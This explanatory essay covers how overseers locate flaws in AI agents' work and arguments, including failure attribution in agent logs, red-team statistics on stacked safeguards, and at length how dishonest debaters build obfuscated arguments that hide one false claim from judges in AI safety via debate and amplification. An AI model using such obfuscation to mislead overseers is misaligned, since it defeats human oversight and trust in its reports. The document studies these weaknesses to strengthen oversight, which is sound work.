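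In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar search on logs of failed tasks from 127 AI agent systems. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which half of a log contained the decisive mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. Even when given the right answer to the original task, GPT-4o found the correct step in only 24% of short logs and 7% of long ones, compared with 19% and 4% for random guessing. GPT-4o had to guess where the mistake was from reading the log, whereas a true binary search tests whether the work is still correct at the midpoint.

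Newer models do better but remain unreliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same collection. The models identified the failing step in 43–52% of logs averaging 9 steps and in 25–39% of logs averaging 29. Some of the difficulty may lie in getting the answer out of a model. On the short logs, the best of three ways of prompting the much smaller Qwen 7B identified the failing step 14% of the time, while a simple classifier using the model's internal activations identified it 48% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled examples.

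Zhang and colleagues call an agent's mistake decisive if the task would succeed once that action was replaced with a correct one and the rest of the run adjusted. If there are several such mistakes, they blame the earliest. This gives an overseer another way to test a suspected step, if they can rerun the task and know what a correct action would have been. Applying the definition by hand was slow. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling 184 failures, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

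An error can become visible long after it entered the argument. Suppose an analyst mistakes a monthly figure for an annual one, and the next fifteen calculations follow correctly from it. The sixteenth gives a company more customers than there are people in the country. A checker who asks only whether each step follows from the previous ones may well blame the sixteenth. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, therefore check each step in both directions, asking whether earlier steps support it and whether it supports the next one. They prove that forward checks alone can't always find the earliest point at which an inconsistency is detectable. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model its answer is wrong and asks which step caused the failure, warning that a misreading can look fine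 for several steps. An overseer who can compare each claim with the facts can catch the mistake where the monthly figure first appears.

If the overseer can't judge intermediate claims, a second party can sometimes help. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes between two parties who trained the same machine-learning model and got different results. Each party keeps fingerprints of the model's state at chosen points in training. A referee compares them to find the first difference, and the parties rerun the stretch of training just before it, recording more often, until the dispute is narrowed to one training step. The referee can do this without knowing what the model should look like halfway through. Earlier work on *Refereed delegation of computation* guarantees that a client with little computing power can get the right answer from several servers if at least one is honest.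 But this approach depends on the parties carrying out the same steps, and two people arguing for opposite conclusions rarely do, so there may be no first difference to find.

### An overflow bug in a program proved correct

A bug in the binary search routine in Java's standard libraries went unnoticed for nine years. Bloch (2006), who wrote the routine, explains in *Extra, Extra* that the same bug had gone undetected for two decades in a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested in his book *Programming Pearls*.

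The routine looks for an item in a sorted array. It keeps two positions, low and high, which mark the ends of the part it still has to search. It then looks at the item halfway between them and discards the half that can't contain the target. To find the halfway position, it calculates (low + high)/2 and drops any fraction. An argument that this works includes three claims:

1. Low and high are positions in the array, and low is no greater than high.
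2. The midpoint is their average, so it lies between them.
3. The midpoint is therefore also a position in the array, and the routine can read the item there.

Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, which can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If a sum is too large, it wraps around and comes out 4,294,967,296 too low. Suppose a version of the routine is searching part of a very large array, with low at 1,200,000,000 and high at 1,300,000,000. Their sum should be 2,500,000,000, but the computer gets −1,794,967,296. Half of that is −897,483,648, which is not a position in any array, so the program stops with an error.

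For these numbers, claim 1 is true and claims 2 and 3 are false. Claim 2 is the first to fail, since the midpoint should have been 1,250,000,000. Someone with only the crash and the list of claims could find this with a calculator.

Claim 2 either was a false lemma or hid one, depending on how the reader interprets the proof. If the proof is about ordinary whole numbers, the formula does give the average, and every step is correct. The proof is then like the one that the cylinder refuted, and the hidden lemma is that low + high fits into 32 bits. That assumption was safe for a long time because the bug can appear only in arrays of about a billion items or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s.

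Locating the flaw let programmers keep the rest of the argument. They could change only the midpoint calculation, to low + (high − low)/2, which gives 1,250,000,000 here without computing the oversized sum. Bloch's original fix for C and C++ was itself flawed because it relied on behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined. He corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out. He concludes that programmers should test a program as well as prove it correct, but admits that they can seldom test every possible input.

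### Checking that the counterexample is real

An author who meets a counterexample can also deny that it is one. In Lakatos's dialogue, a pupil named Delta declares that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron, and he tightens his definition each time a classmate finds another exception. One classmate sarcastically suggests that he define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. Developers can do the same when they say that a failed test doesn't count because no real customer would use the product that way. Sometimes they are right, but they should state any excluded uses before the tests, when they don't yet know which exclusions will be convenient.

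In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed a more objective way to decide whether a counterexample found in a simplified model applies to the real system. Their method was for checking computer hardware. A program called a model checker goes through every state that a design can reach, looking for one that breaks a rule. Real designs have far too many states to check this way, so engineers merge similar states into one. The merged model can do everything the real design can, and usually some things that it can't. A rule that holds for everything the merged model does therefore holds for the real design too, but a failure in the merged model may be spurious, meaning that the real design can't produce it.

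Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. An engineer merges green and yellow into a single state called "go" and asks whether the light always returns to red. In the merged model, "go" can follow "go", because yellow follows green. So the model checker reports a counterexample that the real light can't produce, in which the light turns to "go" and stays there forever.

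The procedure has three stages:

1. Check the rule in the simplified model. If it holds, stop, because it holds in the real system as well.
2. If it fails, try to replay the counterexample in the real system. If the whole sequence is possible there, report a genuine error.
3. If the replay breaks down, find the first point at which it does so, split the merged state responsible, and start again.

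For the traffic light, stage 3 separates green from yellow, and the false alarm disappears. The procedure also found a subtle error in a Fujitsu hardware design with about 500 memory elements and 10,000 lines of description, after refining its simplified model three times. Two existing versions of the model checker had been unable to handle the design.

An overseer can treat failures in simulated tests of AI systems in much the same way. Suppose an AI agent leaks a confidential file in a simulated office. Testers can replay its actions in an isolated copy of the real office's computer system, using dummy files and the real permissions. If the fourth action fails because the real system requires a password, the simulation lacks that check, and the testers should add it and repeat the test. If every action works, the claim that the agent can't leak the file is false.

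Successful tests don't carry over so easily. Clarke and colleagues can trust a pass because their merged model allows every behavior of the real design. But a simulated office usually lacks many of the programs, people and odd situations in a real one, so an agent that behaves well in the simulation may still fail in a real office.

### Refutations that supply no instance

Some refutations prove a conclusion false without giving the overseer a counterexample to trace. Suppose a company claims its software can shorten every 1,000-bit file and restore each one perfectly. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such files but only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two of the originals must shrink to the same file, and the software can't restore both. This proves the claim false but doesn't identify the two files, and finding such a pair may be very hard. Similarly, a computer can show that a large number is not prime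 without finding its factors, which matters for the RSA example in research on debate.

Refutations based on track records have the same limitation. If a laboratory's earlier safety reports have mostly turned out wrong, an overseer has good reason to doubt the new one, but no case to test its claims on.

The overseer can look for a specific counterexample, or check whether the method that refuted the conclusion also refutes any intermediate claims. The company's software might process files in five stages. If the third stage has fewer possible outputs than inputs, two different inputs must produce the same output, so the overseer has located the flaw by the same kind of counting, without an example. An accountant who finds that a company's yearly total is impossible might apply the same test to each month. If neither approach works, the overseer can still reject the conclusion, but has learned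 nothing about which steps to keep.

### One failure in a red-team test

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Whether a failure refutes a developer's claim depends on the kind of claim. One confirmed failure refutes a universal claim, such as "The model never gives out a customer's address." A claim about a rate, such as "The model gives out an address in at most 1 in 10,000 requests," allows for some failures. A claim about the testing, such as "Our testers spent 200 hours and could not get an address," stays true even if someone gets an address the next day, though it is then much less reassuring.

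Suppose the developer claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and an overseer runs 2,000 independent trials drawn from ordinary use. The table gives the chance of seeing different numbers of failures if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000.

| Failures in 2,000 trials | True rate 1 in 10,000 | True rate 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| At least two | 0.018 | 0.59 |
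| At least three | 0.001 | 0.32 |

One failure is slightly worrying but still consistent with the claim. Three or more would be about 280 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 1,000 as at the claimed rate, so the overseer should reject the claim unless they have very strong reasons to believe the developer. Seeing no failures is limited evidence for the claim, since that would happen 14% of the time even at a rate of 1 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the overseer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

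These figures assume that the trials are independent. Three failures from three rewordings of one request may have the same cause. In that case, the overseer has learned little more than from a single failure, and the relevant probability is closer to 0.18 than to 0.001. Testers should therefore group failures that seem to have the same cause before counting them.

Red-team trials are also rarely a sample of ordinary use, because skilled testers choose inputs that they expect to cause trouble. A single failure still refutes a universal claim, however the tester found it. But if 3 of 2,000 hand-picked attempts succeed, that doesn't show that the failure rate among customers is 3 in 2,000, because such inputs might turn up only once in a hundred million ordinary requests. Attackers can repeat an input that works, so a failure that is extremely rare among customers may be routine among attackers.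 A claimed failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer specifies whose requests it covers.

If all 2,000 hand-picked attempts fail, that is better evidence about ordinary customers than 2,000 ordinary requests would be, provided the testers know where the system is likely to be weak. It is poor evidence about attackers more skilled than the testers.

Tracing a failure also works differently when the claims are about rates. Suppose a developer relies on three safeguards against harmful requests: a filter that blocks them, the model's refusals, and a monitor that stops harmful answers. Each safeguard catches 99% of cases, so the developer multiplies the miss rates and claims that only 1 harmful request in a million gets through. In 2,000 trials, one gets through.

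Checking each safeguard separately would not find the error. At a 1% miss rate, each should miss about 20 of the 2,000 requests, so one miss by each is no reason to doubt the 99% figures. But if the combined claim were true, the chance of any request getting past all three would be 0.002. The error is most likely in the multiplication, which is correct only if the safeguards fail independently. This assumption is a hidden lemma, as in the proof that the cylinder refuted. To test it, the overseer can take the 20 or so requests that the filter missed and see how many the model answers. If it answers five, its miss rate on those requests is about 25%, so the developer cannot justify multiplying by 1%.

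## Obfuscated arguments in debate and recursive decomposition

An overseer who can't judge an argument's intermediate claims can't find an error in it without help. Debate relies on a critic to find the error, but this works only if the critic can identify the faulty step.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know most of these terms, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns one inference simple enough for the judge to check.

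The debate examines only a tiny part of the proof, but Irving and colleagues argue that this can be enough. They compare it to Go. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The correct move depends on all the ways the game could unfold, and a single game between strong players is evidence about all of them. In the same way, if a strong critic attacks an argument at its weakest point and fails, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that nobody discussed.

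They also proved a theorem about an idealised debate in which the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single agent gives this judge an answer with a justification, the judge can handle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, the judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is how many primes there are below a huge number.

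But the theorem requires perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic always knows which half of an argument contains the error, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and didn't expect real AI systems to answer everything in PSPACE.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" didn't test this assumption. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued over what it was by revealing pixels to a judge program that couldn't see the rest. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. But the honest debater could see the whole image and simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, so it never faced a lie too complicated for it to see through.

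### Debates about physics

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments with human debaters that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They used questions from the book *Thinking Physics* that are short and need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two debaters who understood the physics argued before judges who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

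The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because a small statistical edge wouldn't have shown a systematic advantage for honesty. Free-text debates fell short of the target, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. When asked about ice of uneven density, one debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question.

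The researchers therefore introduced a stricter format. Each debater supports an answer with a few short claims, the opponent objects to some of them, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online and found that many judged badly, apparently in part because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were careful but didn't know the subject, roughly like a person overseeing a much more capable AI system.

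The new format made it harder to dodge, but it didn't help when the honest debater couldn't find the flaw. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt water further. That argument also assumed no friction, so it had to be wrong, but she couldn't say which step was bad.

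A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing. But Barnes and colleagues didn't want judges to compare the overall strength of two large arguments, because they thought this was less likely to work in subjects the judge doesn't understand. Under their rules, an argument counted as correct if the critic couldn't point out a flaw in it, so the Bernoulli argument would have won.

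Barnes and Christiano then built such arguments deliberately, as trees of claims, for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could build one for every physics question they studied. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every claim in the tree.

They also wrote out parts of honest trees for comparison. One had about 30 claims when it was less than half finished. A dishonest critic could dispute this tree without calling any claim false. The largest disagreement at the bottom was over whether a claim was roughly 100% or 96% likely. Such small doubts add up, since 30 independent claims that are each 96% likely have only a 29% chance of all being true.

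The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask. This threshold comes from scoring the debaters' probabilities with a logarithmic rule. For example, the honest debater might say 99.9% and the dishonest one 96%. The honest debater then gains very little if the claim is true and loses a lot if it is false, so they come out ahead only if the judge thinks the claim is at least 98.9% likely.

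This finding was qualitative. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", but had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can rely on them. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence is that a small group working on physics puzzles built arguments that they themselves couldn't see how to attack.

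### A composite number with no known factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1, so any other remainder shows that an odd n is composite, meaning not prime. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, and dividing that by 15 leaves 4. This shows that 15 is composite without using its factors, 3 and 5.

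In the example, the honest debater runs such a test and defends its result with two claims: that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies that the test is always right when it declares a number composite. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime and picks a number X such that, as far as anyone knows, the factors are equally likely to be on either side of it. The dishonest argument is:

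1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X, other than itself.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If they always knew, they could quickly factor the number by repeatedly halving the range, but encryption relies on numbers like this being hard to factor. Reaching a single candidate takes about 1,000 halvings, so an honest debater who has to guess each time will almost certainly end up at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will see the dishonest debater proved right.

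The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, claiming that the proof that the test works contains a mistake nobody can find. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, a prover who defends every step, and a critic who can't identify a faulty one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that mistakes in the proof about the test would be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. The critic's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas a failure to find the factors is no evidence that the number is prime. Barnes told Filan much the same, adding that the proof is not very long. The example shows how a critic can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, but it doesn't show that a judge will be unable to tell the two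 sides apart.

### One false claim among 1,024

Barnes and Christiano also show how to use formal logic to hide a single false claim in an argument of any size. The statement "P implies Q" (P ⇒ Q) is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Suppose a dishonest debater wants to prove a false claim F. They pick a statement A that neither debater can settle and that has an even chance of being true, and make two claims:

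1. A
2. A ⇒ F

Together these prove F. But F is false, so exactly one of the claims is false. It is claim 1 if A is false and claim 2 if A is true, and nobody knows which.

The debater then splits each claim again, using two more undecided statements, B and C:

- Claim 1 becomes (1.1) B ⇒ A and (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.
- Claim 2 becomes (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F).

| A | B | C | The only false claim |
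|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

In every split, both parts are true if the claim being split is true. If that claim is false, exactly one part is false, and the new undecided statement determines which. However often the debater repeats this, the bottom of the tree still has only one false claim.

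After ten rounds of splitting, the tree has 1,024 claims at the bottom. If the judge checks 50 of them at random, the chance of finding the false one is 50/1,024, or 4.9%. An honest critic who looks at any one of these claims can only say that it is 99.9% likely to be true.

In practice, such an argument might look ridiculous. If A were "the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is even", claim 2 might be "if that digit is even, RSA-2048 is prime", and a judge would question the connection. For ordinary debates, Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend subclaims that sound relevant. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions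 to make the original answer easy to defend.

A counting problem can go wrong in much the same way. Barnes and colleagues imagine debaters who know the correct total for a large range and can count small blocks exactly, but can only estimate anything in between. Suppose the range has 1,024 blocks and the dishonest debater's total is 8 too high. They spread the excess evenly at each split, so the count for each half looks plausible. If their estimates are good, only about 8 blocks end up with a wrong count. A critic who picks a half at random at each of the ten splits reaches one of those blocks less than 1% of the time.

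### The judge's dilemma

Suppose a judge faces an argument with 1,024 basic claims and a critic who says that one of them must be false but can't say which. The judge could insist on a located flaw or take the critic's word:

| Judge's rule | False argument with a hidden flaw | True argument with a dishonest critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the critic locates a flaw | Usually accepts a falsehood | Accepts the truth |
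| Reject if the critic insists there is a flaw | Rejects the falsehood | Rejects the truth |

Checking a sample of claims barely helps. A true argument always passes 50 random checks, and a false argument built by the recipe passes them 95.1% of the time. If the judge starts at even odds, passing all 50 checks raises the probability that the argument is true only to 51%.

Either rule would also teach debaters bad habits in training, and calling such debates a draw isn't much better. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a method that always ends in a draw is useless.

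Barnes has since described this as a problem of completeness, the requirement that a true claim can be successfully defended. The other requirement is soundness, which means that a false claim is caught. A judge can protect soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then also ignore many correct ones.

Obfuscated arguments greatly reduce what debate can do in theory. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the questions that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class in which a written proof of manageable length can convince a checker who makes some random choices. When a reader suggested that debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and then quote from each other's, Barnes replied that this would work only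 for arguments short enough to write out. If someone can check that many steps, there is little need for a debate, because both sides could submit complete proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every line.

### Rules that fix other problems

The researchers did find ways to stop several other dishonest tactics. These methods all help a critic who knows what is wrong show it to the judge.

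Meta-debate is the extra question of whether a round's claims, taken together, support the conclusion. In an obfuscated argument they do. F follows from A and A ⇒ F, so the critic has nothing to attack there.

Cross-examination deals with shifting definitions. In the iceberg debates, a dishonest debater said that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the critic disputed the increase, and the ice and air together when the critic disputed the spill. Cross-examination lets the critic question a copy of the debater saved just after it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers consistently, the critic attacks whichever claim that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the critic shows the judge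 the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in one version for human debaters, a teammate who hasn't seen the later rounds answers instead.

But someone using an obfuscated argument can define every term precisely and answer every question consistently, because they don't know where the flaw is either.

Another rule deducts a small part of a debater's score each time they choose which claim to discuss next. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest critic can accept several deductions because reaching the flaw wins back all the lost points, while a dishonest critic of a sound argument keeps losing points and never finds a flaw. This stops debaters from stalling, but an honest critic who doesn't know where the flaw is also keeps losing points and usually loses the debate.

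Conditional answers let a critic express this kind of doubt accurately. If the critic could only say that A and A ⇒ F are each 50% likely, the judge might multiply these and think both had a 25% chance of being true together. Under the rule, the critic can say that A is 50% likely and that A ⇒ F is certainly false if A is true, which correctly implies that the argument fails.

In the tree with 1,024 claims, the critic can likewise say that if the other 1,023 claims are true, the last one must be false. But the judge can't confirm this by inspecting the last claim, which is almost certainly true taken by itself. A dishonest critic could say the same about the last step of a sound argument. The judge then has to weigh the critic's reasons for disbelieving the conclusion against the prover's reasons for believing it. The rules were meant to avoid this kind of comparison between two large arguments.

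### Iterated amplification

Christiano's iterated amplification has the same weakness, although nobody has to argue for a false answer. A person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to helpers, who may split them again. Each helper sees only their own part. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One helper looks up climates, another flight prices and another travel restrictions.

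AI models then take over the helpers' work. One model learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. A second model learns to imitate a person who can hand tasks to copies of the first, and who can therefore answer larger questions. After many rounds of this, a single model should give the answer a huge team of helpers would have reached.

In a reply to readers of the 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, Barnes says that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in recursive decomposition is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose someone wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges, each equally likely to contain the smaller factor. The helpers can't search their ranges, so each reports that theirs probably contains no factor. If the person who asked treats each report as a "no", they will wrongly conclude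 that the number is prime, even though every helper answered honestly and as well as they could.

Reporting probabilities wouldn't prevent this. Each helper could say that their range is 99.9% likely to contain no factor, but a person at the top who treated the answers as independent would still think the number had about a 37% chance of being prime. The right answer depends on knowing that exactly one range contains the smaller factor, and a helper who sees only one range can't know that.

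A person could choose a decomposition like this by accident. Barnes says that it isn't always possible to tell a bad decomposition with a wrong answer from a good one with a right answer without unpacking the entire tree, which the method is meant to avoid.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a more formal model to describe the work required. In this model, AI systems can use shortcuts that people can't check directly. Suppose a solution uses 1,000 shortcuts, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can check. Writing everything out takes a million steps. A debate that expands only one disputed shortcut takes about 2,000, as long as the critic knows which one to dispute. If exactly one shortcut is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic may have to expand them all, which again takes about a million steps.

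Researchers have less practical evidence about amplification than about debate. Barnes told Filan that testing a tree of 30 questions takes 30 people if each sees only their own part, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

### Whether obfuscated arguments are rare or easy to recognise

Some readers of the 2020 post thought that obfuscated arguments might be recognizable. One suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the reasons for suspicion would be hard to defend. A physicist may feel from experience that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will be clean, without being able to prove it. In a debate, the expert has to explain that suspicion to a judge who has never solved such problems.

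Barnes's experience suggests that this depends on the subject. She told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because it tracked individual forces when an argument about energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable approach looked like.

Barnes and Christiano consider two other possible warning signs, neither of which is reliable. The first is that obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many claims all being true, but so were Barnes and Christiano's honest argument trees. The second is that an obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached their belief. But honest experts often reach conclusions by shortcuts and instinct, and have to construct a different, longer argument for a layperson.

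It may also be hard to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims. Barnes has said it is plausible that her recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. For instance, if A is relevant enough to persuade a judge, an expert may well know something about whether it is true, which gives the expert a clue about which half to attack. But she has also pointed out that people may not be naturally good at this strategy and that machine-learning models might be better at it. How hard a few researchers found it is weak evidence of what a model could learn over many thousands of debates.

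The most hopeful possibility is that honest debaters can usually avoid fragile arguments. Barnes thinks counterexamples, where a model knows something but has no compact argument for it, are easy to find, though they may be relatively rare. She also thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

Random checks work far better on an argument of that kind. If a conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the claims are wrong, 50 random checks will find a wrong one at least 99.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the tree with a single false claim. Similarly, prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, can establish a true claim only if the argument for it still holds despite small errors in the probabilities of its parts.

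## Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

One way to stop a prover from hiding a flaw is to make them write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) turned this idea into a set of debate rules.

Their example is an AI model that drafts a legal contract. Every passage has to be right because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars, but having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. Under the new rules, Alice writes the contract and a complete argument that it does what the client wants. Bob points to a step in the argument that he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step.

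The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater can win using little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. After training, the models debate without a human, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. It is reasonable to require Bob to locate a flaw here because he can check every step, so if he is competent and finds no flaw, there probably isn't one.

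The judge can do very little of the work. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation made of simple logical operations with two inputs each. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. With 2²⁰ operations (about a million), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and 3 more to see its inputs and result. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit. But this result assumes that the debaters, who do nearly all the work, have unlimited computing power.

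Requiring debaters to write everything out also gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, which is that they expand only the part they disagree about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares the requirement to making a programmer document how and why every piece of their code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

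### The rules of prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras first published prover-estimator debate in June 2025. It goes back to expanding one part at a time, but Bob, the critic, now only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong. In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to pick out the false subclaim.

In the July 2026 version, a debate goes as follows:

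1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the claim into subclaims. Both debaters know the rule for combining them, for example that the claim is true if at least two of three subclaims are.
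4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw with that probability marks it true or false for scoring purposes. He can take the earlier draws into account.
5. The combining rule turns the draws into a verdict on the current claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing. Bob's score is the opposite of hers.
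6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.
7. In the last round, a human judge's answer replaces the draws.

Each round is worth more than the one before by a fixed factor, say 100.

Suppose the claim is true and Alice is honest, but Bob gives it a probability of only 10%. Alice says this is too low and offers three independent sources, any two of which would be enough. If Bob admits that each source is 95% likely to be right, the draws support the claim 99% of the time and Alice earns about 0.89 on average. If he gives each source 20% instead, the draws support the claim 10% of the time, which fits his first answer. But he is now badly wrong about all three sources, and Alice can pick one and continue at 100 times the stakes. Eventually Bob or the judge starts telling the truth, and Alice then wins more than the total she could have lost before.

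### How to win without finding the flaw

Suppose Alice is defending a false claim with four subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the old rules, Bob would have to guess, and he would attack a true subclaim three times out of four.

Under the new rules, Bob can give the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 75%. Alice has to pick a subclaim and bet against him. If she says 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. The subclaim is true three times out of four, so on average she earns (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.75) = 0. Saying "too high" also earns 0 on average, and saying "about right" always earns 0. She can make a profit only if she knows more than Bob about which subclaim is false.

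Bob's estimates for the subclaims also have to fit his estimate for the main claim. If the four draws were independent, they would all come out true 32% of the time, even though Bob has said the main claim can't be true. So the rules let him take earlier draws into account. If the first three come out true, he can say the fourth subclaim is certainly false.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares judging a fragile argument to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can say where they are. The reviewer can give low probabilities to the programmer's claims that the code works, and the programmer can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. To win, the programmer has to supply enough tests to make the code credible, even if no single test proves much.

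The prover therefore has to find a flaw in the critic's doubts, and the critic no longer has to find one in the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for more complicated arguments too. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that takes not much more computation and gives probabilities she can't, on average, tell from the truth. They construct Bob's strategy by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them wherever Alice could spot a difference from the right answers. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a compact strategy exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

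The strategy is also practical only if Alice lists few subclaims at a time. With q subclaims, the bound on the strategy's size includes a factor of 2²𐞥, which is about 1,000 for 5 subclaims and about a million for 10. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. In a reply to a reader of the 2025 post, Irving said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer through arguments in ways that Bob can't defend against.

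The rewards in the theorem are small. For a question of length n, an honest Alice with a suitable argument earns nearly 1/n on average, while one who always answers wrongly earns close to nothing. Still, if the question has length 1,000 and the full argument has n² steps, trainers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, compared with a million if Bob picked subclaims at random. They can also tell whether training has worked by whether Alice's average reward is above a known threshold.

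### Stability and its corrected definition

An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims make little difference to the main claim. She must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly.

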